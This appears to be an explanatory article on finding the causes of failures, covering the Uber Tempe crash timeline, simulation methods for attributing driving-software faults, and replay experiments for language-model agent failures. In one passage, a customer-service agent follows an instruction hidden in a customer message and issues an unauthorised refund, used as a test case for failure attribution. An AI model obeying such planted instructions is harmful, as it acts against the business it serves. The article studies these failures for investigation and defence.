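| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
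| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

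Even without the delay, the software would not have had time to reach full braking in the 1.2 seconds that remained. It limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds.

When the software reclassifies an object and drops its tracking history, it represents an object that has been crossing the road the same way as one that has been standing in the same place. Unlike the skid and the worker in the warehouse, these two objects have different futures, so merging them made the predictions worse.

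The merge affected the software's working model but not the log. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber played back the recorded sensor data for the investigators, who used it to build the timeline. If the recorder had saved only the software's final description of the scene, the log would have shown a bicycle in the car's lane but not the earlier changes in classification.

The timeline does not establish that keeping the tracking history would have saved the woman. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history of her movement but still predicted that she would travel along the lane, because it usually expected vehicles and bicycles to do so. According to NTSB, the predictions were also wrong because the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

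### What would have prevented the crash

Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But NTSB notes that this version kept the tracking history when an object's class changed and no longer delayed emergency braking, among other changes, so the test does not show which change led to the earlier recognition and braking. To find out, Uber would have had to test the changes one at a time.

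The test is fairly strong evidence of what would have happened that evening with the new software. The recorded data hold the background noise fixed until the moment the car would have started to brake. After that, the sensors would have recorded something different, so the analyst needs a model of what would have followed. The model hardly matters here, because the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from 45 mph at the software's braking limit takes about 29 metres, plus a few more while the braking builds up, so the car could have stopped well short of the woman whatever she did next.

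A second test depends more on her behaviour. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated what this system would have done for 20 combinations of walking speed and crossing angle. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Video from the car shows her looking towards it about a second before the impact, and nobody knows whether she would have stopped with more time to react.

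Volvo also chose the variations to cover a range, not in proportion to how likely each was, so 17 out of 20 doesn't mean an 85% chance of avoiding the crash. But a physical test supports the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

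The operator could probably have prevented the crash as well. Cabin video shows that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed software information, but the tablet's records show no interaction, and her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond in time.

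The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It rarely reviewed its cabin videos, which could have revealed phone use. The NTSB also cited the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

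If these findings are right, an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better software would each probably have prevented the death on its own, so each failure was probably a but-for cause. The test finds several causes in Tempe because all the backups failed, unlike in the rock-throwing example. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives every but-for cause the same degree of responsibility, 1, so it does not rank the operator above the company. The NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

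The car's log alone could not have supported all of these findings. Investigators learned about the reduced crews and the neglected videos from company records and interviews. The log's footage from the forward-facing camera also understated how well a driver could see at the site. The woman becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable for a human driver. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the footage suggested, and a police officer driving the same car spotted a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away.

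### Replacing components with perfect ones

Investigators can rerun a simulated crash with one component changed, which they couldn't do with the crash in Tempe. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) uses the Tempe crash to show why this would help. The timeline shows that the predicted paths were wrong, but not whether the component that predicts paths was itself faulty or merely received bad classifications, or whether the planner could have handled a jaywalking pedestrian anyway.

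Their method applies to software made up of separate components for perception, prediction, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control. The simulator already knows where everything is and where it will go, so it can supply perfect output for perception, prediction and localisation. Perfect control means moving the simulated car exactly along its planned path. Nobody knows how to build a perfect planner, so the method tests the planner by elimination:

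1. Replace the other components with perfect ones and run the scenario again. If the car still crashes or breaks a rule, the planner is at fault. The method then reports the first planned path that breaks a driving rule.
2. Otherwise, replace perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time. The first component whose replacement prevents the failure is the cause.
3. Search that component's messages for the latest point at which switching to perfect output would still have prevented the failure.

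Wan and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The method identified the right component and the right message for all eight real bugs they collected, and cut the number of messages a developer had to examine by at least 98.5%. It took about three minutes when the planner was at fault and 15 to 20 minutes for most other faults, while experienced researchers often spent half a day or more on one recording. However, seven of the eight real bugs were in the planner, so only one tested the second and third steps. The researchers also inserted faults into every component. For these, the method always found the right component and missed the right message only once, for a fault in control.

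Replacing components with perfect versions one at a time can miss causes. If localisation and control both have faults serious enough to cause a crash, replacing either alone does not prevent it, so the procedure identifies no component as the cause. This is the same problem as with the two rock-throwers. The result also depends on the order of the tests, because testing stops at the first replacement that prevents the crash. In a simulated version of Tempe, perfect perception would have kept the woman classified as a "pedestrian", and the software might then have used her movements to predict that she would cross. If so, the method would attribute the crash to perception, and testing would end before showing that perfect prediction would also have prevented it.

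A different problem is that assuming perfect control can hide a planner's mistake. If the warehouse robot drove fast and skidded, the method would clear the planner and blame control, because a robot with perfect control never skids. But the planner chose the speed, so blaming control is fair only if a real controller could have coped with the floor at that speed. The result depends on the standard of control used for comparison, just as credit assignment depends on the baseline policy.

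### Discarding frames before looking for causes

Recordings of test drives contain long stretches where nothing relevant seems to happen. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) shortens each recording before analysing it. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes each frame by features such as nearby junctions, nearby road users and the car's current manoeuvre. It then cuts the recording into segments where these features change.

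A frame counts as irrelevant if there is no junction, crosswalk or stop sign, the car is not near or approaching another road user, and the software has not marked any road user as one to treat with caution or to ignore. The tool discards a segment if more than 80% of its frames are irrelevant, but always keeps the last segment before the crash.

Sun and colleagues checked what this loses by counting the critical frames, in which the car's behaviour breaks rules they derived from California's driver handbook and traffic laws. They compared their filter with keeping only the last few seconds.

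| Method | Frames removed | Critical frames kept |
|---|---|---|
| ACAV's filter | 62.23% | 94.41% |
| Keep the last 4 seconds | 76.74% | 72.26% |
| Keep the last 8 seconds | 54.40% | 82.92% |
| Keep the last 16 seconds | 16.29% | 91.35% |

The filter does better than any fixed length, but it still discards about one critical frame in 18. Another method, which shrinks repetitive stretches of a recording, kept only 30.81% of the critical frames. Sun and colleagues consider that method unsuitable for finding causes because it distorts how long events lasted and how they related in time.

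The tool then compares the car's plan in each critical frame with what the other road users did later in the recording. It first checks whether the software ignored the road user that the car hit, then whether it mispredicted that road user's path. If the predictions were right, the tool looks for a bad decision, such as overtaking at a junction, and then for an unsafe speed. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, the tool reports that the car was out of control.

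In one example, the tool shortened a recording from 17 seconds to 4. The car had overtaken a vehicle at a junction because the software had not correctly predicted the path of a second vehicle. By the time it did, the car was travelling at 39 km/h, less than 14 metres from the second vehicle, and the software decided to give way too late. A report based only on that final decision would have found nothing wrong with it.

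The tool found at least one causal event in 103 of 110 simulated crashes. The other seven were minor scrapes. Sun and colleagues checked the results by replaying the recordings, which doesn't test whether a crash would still happen without a given event. All the crashes took place in rain or snow, and the tool reported that the car was out of control in all 103, so that finding does little to distinguish one crash from another. At junctions, the tool reported 39 cars out of control but only 33 other causal events, so it gave no other cause for at least six of those crashes.

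A stronger test used 1,206 crashes from versions of Apollo into which the researchers had inserted faults. The tool correctly identified the cause in 96.44% of crashes due to prediction faults and 85.73% of those due to planning faults. In this test, an event counted as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. That suits a permanent fault but is a poor general rule, since a driver can follow the car in front too closely for ten minutes and then crash because of a one-second glance at a phone.

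The filter can also hide a cause because it relies on the software's own messages. If the software never detects a pedestrian, the frame looks like an empty road, and the filter would treat it as irrelevant unless it was near a junction or crosswalk. The tool reports five kinds of cause, none of which is a failure to detect something. In Tempe, a filter of this kind would also have removed useful evidence about the operator. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

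Missing categories in a log have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues applied their tool to Autoware, another open-source driving system, they found that Autoware's messages had no field for the priority given to each road user and none for driving decisions, so they used default values for both. The tool still ran, but it could not identify wrong priorities or bad decisions as causes. A user who saw only its output might conclude that Autoware never made such errors.

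### Changing the surroundings and then the software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) looks for two causes of each crash: something in the surroundings that triggered it and a software setting that allowed it. In one example, a simulated car stops in a roundabout, where another vehicle might hit it. The car's driving software, LAV, estimates the probability that it should brake and brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1.

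The method recreates the crash in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and other road users. It then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the crash without changing the software. In the roundabout, removing a red truck is enough. The truck looked somewhat like a red traffic light, which raised the estimated probability to about 0.2.

This search also produces a similar run without a crash. The method compares the messages the components exchanged in the two runs and looks for the earliest component whose messages suddenly diverge. It then searches for the smallest change to that component's settings that prevents the crash in the original surroundings. Here, that change raises the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.2.

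Identifying the component first makes the last step practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and comparing messages ruled out about 86% of them on average. Without that comparison, the search found nothing within 12 hours.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 144 simulated failures of 12 types and found a responsible setting for ten of the types. The other two types accounted for seven failures. In one, other vehicles hit the car from the side or from behind, and in the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and ran off the road. No setting would have helped in either case, because the software lacked the necessary features.

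This method and the one that uses perfect components were both tried on cases in which Apollo refuses to drive between two obstacles despite having enough room. They led to the same setting, the sideways distance the car keeps from obstacles. Feng and colleagues' method found it directly, while Wan and colleagues narrowed the search from about 400,000 lines of code to 53 by comparing the code that ran when the planner failed with the code that ran when it succeeded. The agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either result alone.

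But a setting that can prevent a crash is not always the underlying fault. In the roundabout, the more basic error is that a neural network confused a truck with a traffic light. The method cannot identify this error because it varies only settings. In another case, in which the car stopped for the wrong traffic light, the method raised the same threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting would brake only when the network's confidence was very high, which could be dangerous at a real red light. Feng and colleagues tested their new settings on 200 further cases, and the car completed more of its trips, but those cases were small variations on the original runs.

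The method also favours changes that leave the car's path before the crash almost the same. Without this preference, it could prevent any crash by keeping the car parked. But the preference also counts against earlier causes. If a car approached a junction too fast, a lower speed limit in the software might have prevented the crash, but it would also have changed the whole approach. The researchers keep only the last 30 seconds of each recording, so any cause before then is excluded.

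These methods need messages between separate components. Feng and colleagues say that if the driving software were a single neural network, their method could identify the red truck as a cause, but not a component or setting. An investigator would have to examine the network's internal state, as with the chess networks.

### When identical runs differ

Rerunning a scenario with one thing changed shows the effect of that change only if everything else stays the same. Wan and colleagues found that two runs of the same scenario do not produce exactly the same messages, because the components run at slightly different times and the car is in slightly different places. They could not replace a particular message from the original run, since the new run might not contain it.

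They therefore group messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration, rounded to fixed steps. With steps of 0.2 metres, messages sent at 3 metres and 3.1 metres along the road fall into the same group if everything else matches. This is another merge, and it ignores the car's surroundings. While a car waits at a crossing, its position, speed and acceleration don't change, so a message sent before a pedestrian appears is grouped with one sent afterwards. The researchers suspect that differences between runs also explain why their method reported the wrong message for one inserted fault, the only one it got wrong. Some of the car's original states never occurred in the new run, so the method had to use the most similar ones.

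Such differences can also make an irrelevant change look like a cause. Suppose a crash happens again in 90% of unaltered reruns. A change that has no effect will then seem to prevent the crash 10% of the time. An investigator who tries 20 such changes, with one rerun for each, has an 88% chance of finding at least one that seems to work. Repeating both the unaltered run and each altered run shows whether the crash disappears more often with the change than it does by chance.

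Rerunning a simulation is not enough to recover the counterfactual, because each rerun may draw new background noise. The investigator also has to restore the noise from the original run, including the state of any random number generators.

Video models of driving, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, make this harder because they can leave out a recorded event without the user knowing. If that event caused a crash, almost any new trajectory would seem to prevent the crash. An investigator can guard against this by first running the model with the original trajectory. If the event is missing from that run too, its absence from the altered run is not evidence about the new trajectory's effect.

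## Replaying the failures of language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment program, and reading the results before choosing its next action. The choice is partly random, so two runs of the same task can differ. Researchers test these agents in simulated workplaces such as AppWorld, where applications keep their data from one action to the next. In other tests, agents repair real bugs in copies of open-source software. A program then checks the result.

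When an agent fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. They can ask a person or another language model to read the transcript and identify the step. Or they can restore the agent's environment to an earlier state, change one thing and let the agent continue.

### The decisive step

Both approaches usually look for the decisive step. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, call an action a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several actions qualify, they choose the earliest:

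t* = the smallest t for which the run succeeds after a correction at step t.

This is the but-for test with a rule for choosing among its results, so like that test, it can miss both mistakes when either one alone would have ruined the task.

Choosing the earliest step is also disputable. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent makes up a fact at step 3, and a second agent, meant to catch such errors, misses it at step 5. Correcting the fact would have saved the run, so the earliest-error rule selects step 3. Chen and colleagues would select step 5, because the run was still recoverable until the second agent missed the error, though a developer might sensibly fix either agent.

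It is hard to tell from a transcript which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that language-model judges reached an accuracy of about 14% at best on an early collection of failures. Wang and colleagues first convert the transcript into a graph showing how the steps depend on each other. On the same collection, their method finds the labelled step in 29% of failures from hand-built systems and 52% of failures from automatically generated ones.

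These scores measure agreement with labels that people assigned by reading, and such labels can be wrong. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checks labels of this kind by restarting agents from many points in 47 recorded runs to estimate the chance of success after each step. If a step caused the failure, the chance should drop there. But 107 of the 162 labels from judges marked a step with no drop. Judges tended to mark the place where the agent stated a wrong idea or acted on it, and the chance of success had usually fallen before that.

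### A snapshot that left out the noise

A replay is better evidence than a transcript only if the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restored states match, using an environment where an agent fills hidden slots in a grid by calling tools that can fail at random. Instead of a language model, they ran a fixed program that had the right answers and tried each slot up to ten times. They took snapshots of 24 states, covering six subject areas, tasks with 5 or 21 hidden slots, and points one-third and two-thirds of the way through the task.

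The researchers had already checked their snapshots by restoring five copies of each and comparing the copies' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if any of the data change. With random tool failures switched off, all 108 distinct states they tried passed. The check also caught all 45 errors they deliberately introduced.

Then they switched the failures on. A computer usually takes its "random" numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value called the seed. By the time of the snapshot, the live run had used part of this sequence, and the snapshot did not record how much. A restored process with the same seed therefore read from a different position, so different tool calls failed.

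| How the researchers recreated the state | States that differed from the live run, failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the task again with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Replayed the recorded actions up to that point | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored the snapshot and the position in the sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

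The five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states at both failure rates because they all started from the same wrong position. A developer who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. It was little better than starting with unrelated random numbers, which the researchers calculated would have produced a difference in about 45% of states at the lower rate and 84% at the higher.

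The final grade never differed, because the program retried failed calls until they worked. Checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. A real agent might not keep retrying.

The missing position is part of the background noise that a counterfactual has to hold fixed. If the replay draws fresh noise, an irrelevant change can seem to help, as in reruns of driving crashes. Suppose an agent's payment call times out, the agent tries again, and the customer pays twice. If the call happens not to time out in the replay, the customer pays once, whatever the investigator changed. This kind of noise is unusually easy to handle because the software can save it, so nobody has to infer it from the log.

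Besides random numbers, a restore can miss data that a program holds in memory. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved databases back into AppWorld, the program at first kept using the versions in its memory. It gave no error message, and only a comparison of the restored data with the saved data revealed the fault.

### A standard for claims about an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should support the claim with an experiment. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the supposed cause. The researcher might correct errors in the history, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute harmless text of equal length, or insert an error or a summary.

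The researcher should also measure how often a restored run with an unaltered history agrees with the original, and should decide in advance what rate is good enough. The restored run has to match the original exactly, including its random numbers, if the question is what would have happened in that particular run. If the question is how often agents fail from a given point, the restored runs only need to have the same distribution of results, so the researcher can use fresh noise and repeat the run many times. An attribution method that needs fewer resources also meets the standard if someone has validated it against experiments of this kind.

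Changing an agent's history without changing its environment can create an impossible situation. If the agent deleted a file by mistake, editing its history to say that it kept the file does not bring the file back. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that such an experiment measures only the effect of what the agent reads. Measuring the full effect of the deletion requires restarting from before it happened.

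The standard is still a proposal. The snapshot experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how much these differences change a real agent's behaviour. The researchers have designed a larger study but have not yet run it. Exact replay may also be impossible when another company hosts the model. In four comparisons of identical requests with the same seed, a hosted model never gave the same answer twice, while a system the researchers controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four comparisons are few, but other work the researchers cite also finds that hosted models vary from run to run. An investigator can replay a hosted model's recorded answers up to the point of the change, but the prompts after that are new and have no recorded answers.

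### Logs without inputs

Many transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent ignores a customer's deadline, the fault lies with the agent if the deadline was in its prompt, or with an earlier component that left it out. The output looks the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues examined an existing collection of 184 failures with output-only logs and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

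They then built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with complete records. It stores the full input, the output and the results of tool calls for every step, along with the system's design and a copy of it that others can run. The table gives the accuracy of a language-model judge that could search these records.

| Records available to the judge | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
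| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs or system details | 54% | 17% |

Complete records raised the judge's accuracy in identifying the responsible step by about three-quarters, but only to 30%. Letting it rerun the system and test its guesses raised accuracy only to 33%. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Agreement with the labels is also a limited measure, because the experts who wrote them had only moderate to substantial agreement on the step before they discussed the difficult cases.

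Even a log of every agent's inputs can omit what happens between an agent and its tools. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) traces how a call can change between the language model and the program that carries it out. The transcript shows the call as the model wrote it, so these changes don't appear there. A judge that read whole transcripts blamed the model for 97 of 102 failures, and at least 41 of those verdicts were wrong according to human labels.

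### Summaries in place of histories

A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once, or than its owner wants to pay for, so many agents compact their history. When the text passes a set limit, a language model writes a summary that replaces the earlier messages. Each later summary is based partly on the one before it.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the effect of summarizing an agent's history at 590 compaction points in AppWorld. At each point they recreated the state of the applications and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the new summary or the history from just before it. On the first action, agents with the summary had about 11 more errors per 100 runs. They also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second action on. Within five actions, the published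 totals come to about one extra failed or repeated action for every two summaries. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reproduced these totals.

Lost facts do not fully explain this, since an agent in AppWorld can look them up again. Min and colleagues suggest that the agent loses track of where it is in the task. They sampled an agent's next action from the point just before it finished its task, using different versions of the history. Under the tightest limit they report, agents with a summary ended the task in 45% of samples, compared with 67% for agents with the full history. Agents with only the most recent messages ended it in 77%, although they had lost most of the earlier history.

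The comparison depends on both continuations starting from the same state. Min and colleagues recreated each state by rerunning the recorded actions. They checked that the actions matched, but did not check that the resulting states did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp think it plausible that the states matched, because these tests had no random tool failures and their own small trials in AppWorld found no mismatches, but nobody has checked this at the 590 points.

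A better instruction for writing summaries recovered some of the success lost to compaction. On a separate set of tasks, the success rate was 86% without compaction, 71% with the best earlier instruction, and 77% with the new one. A later study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), found that most summaries cause a little extra work and a few cause severe harm. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to any one summary, so explaining a single failure requires testing the summaries in that run.

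Merging the warehouse robot's dangerous states left every prediction intact, but summarising a language-model agent's messages usually changes what the agent does next, so the summary can itself be a cause of the failure. Even a summary with no effect on the agent's behaviour could hide a cause. For example, an agent whose summary reads "deliver to 12 Mill Lane" will send the parcel there whether the address came from the customer, an outdated database or the agent's own guess. If the parcel goes to the wrong place, who is to blame depends on where the address came from, so an investigator needs the original messages. To understand the agent's later decisions, the investigator also needs the summary exactly as the agent received it.

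### Damage that an agent leaves behind

Some causes lie outside the conversation. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) grouped 304 bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of related bugs and had agents fix the bugs in each chain in order. In one version of the test, the researchers reset the code before each bug so that it contained the correct fixes for all the earlier ones. In the other, the agent continued with the code as its own earlier fixes had left it.

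Across seven language models and three ways of managing the history, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs after a reset and 36.5% in inherited code. The later bugs were not inherently harder. GPT-5.5 fixed 76% of the third bugs in a chain after a reset but only 28% in inherited code. On first bugs, where it had nothing to inherit, its results were nearly the same in both versions. Letting agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next barely helped, and they fixed 36.9% on average.

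The researchers call a failure a chain error if the agent fixes the bug after a reset but not in inherited code. Among agents that kept their full history within each task, 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs were chain errors. Where the researchers could trace the error to a single file, the agent had earlier done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much. In one project, the correct fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the bug report named. It later made the right change for another bug, but a test still failed because the earlier fix was incomplete.

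Some of the 318 may be due to chance, since an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next even when the code is identical. The researchers also warn that a few of the later tests require things that nobody could have worked out from the earlier bug reports. But the steady decline along the chains in every model is too large to be due to chance.

An investigator who reads only the transcript of the failed task will see a reasonable change followed by a failed test. The decisive step happened in an earlier task, which may have a separate log. Restoring the code to its state at the start of the failed task doesn't help either, because that code already contains the damage.

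### Three ways to replay a failure

Three recent projects attribute failures by rerunning agents. Shah's Causal Agent Replay resamples a step, and *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) corrects one. *Who&When Pro* describes a way to insert an error into a successful run.

| Project | Stays as recorded | Runs again | Basis for trusting the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | the actions before the chosen step | that step and everything after it, many times | artificial cases with a known cause |
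| CausalFlow | the steps before the chosen step | the later steps, or a prediction of how they would end | the task now succeeds, or a model predicts that it would |
| Who&When Pro | the first part of a successful run | everything after the inserted error | the researchers inserted the error themselves |

In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To test a step, the tool has the same model choose again at that step and then continues the run to the end. It repeats this to estimate how often the run still goes wrong.

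Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. If the tool redraws the order lookup, the agent gets another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup also seems to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step where redrawing still makes a clear difference, which here is the refund decision. This rule and the earliest-error rule can select different steps from the same run.

A failure may also require two mistakes together. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, and the task fails only if both do. In the recorded run, both went wrong. If the tool keeps both steps as recorded, failure is certain. If it keeps one, the probability is 0.3, and if it redraws both, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Shah uses the Shapley value, which here averages over the two orders of fixing the steps:

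½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455 for each step.

In a test of this kind, the tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about 0 for a third that made no difference. This shows that the calculation works when the cause is known, but Shah validated the tool only on such artificial cases. Redrawing also misses any mistake the model always makes. If the hidden instruction fools the agent every time, redrawing any step changes nothing, and the investigator has to remove the instruction from the message instead, which the tool can also do.

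Bonagiri and colleagues ask a language model for three small corrections to each step and hold the step responsible if at least one leads to success. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs. But they could rerun the later steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, in arithmetic, web search and medical research, a model predicted the outcome, so those results are closer to a judge's opinion than to a replay. Success after a correction is also weak evidence that the original step was at fault, since a correction late in a run can make up for a much earlier mistake.

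The pipeline behind *Who&When Pro* starts with a successful run. It replays the beginning exactly, inserts an error and keeps the run if it then fails. This has produced 12,326 failures with a known faulty step, far more than people could label by hand. The label is most secure if the rest of the run would have succeeded without the error. The original success supports this but does not prove it, because the agent makes new random choices after the insertion.

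Inserted errors can also leave traces that natural ones do not. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one of the eight text-based systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stops where the error begins, so a judge could find the step by noticing the gap, without understanding the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that none of the three projects reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

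### Which records to keep

After a real incident, investigators can replay only what someone has saved. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The paper distinguishes what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep and give to investigators on request.

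Public records fall well short of this. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 events involving AI agents and note that general incident databases rarely record the mechanism of a failure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. It mentions using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, but these usually contain less detail than the transcripts that judges already struggle with.

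Full logging takes storage, though careful design can reduce the amount. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to its history. Saving the complete input at every step takes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens. Saving only what each step adds takes 100,000, and an investigator can still rebuild every input if the log also includes each summary and the point at which it replaced the earlier messages. Snapshots of the workplace can be much larger. Some real actions, such as sending an email, also cannot be safely repeated during a replay.

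Privacy is harder to protect, because complete inputs can include customers' messages, medical details and passwords. Leaving the logs with the developer until an investigator asks for them limits who reads them, but they can still leak, and the developer may be the party under investigation. Deleting them quickly reduces the risk of a leak, but the ChainSWE results suggest that a mistake may do its harm only several tasks later, after the log that contains it is gone. Developers can keep the position in the random-number sequence for longer, because it contains nothing about the customer and takes up a few kilobytes at most.
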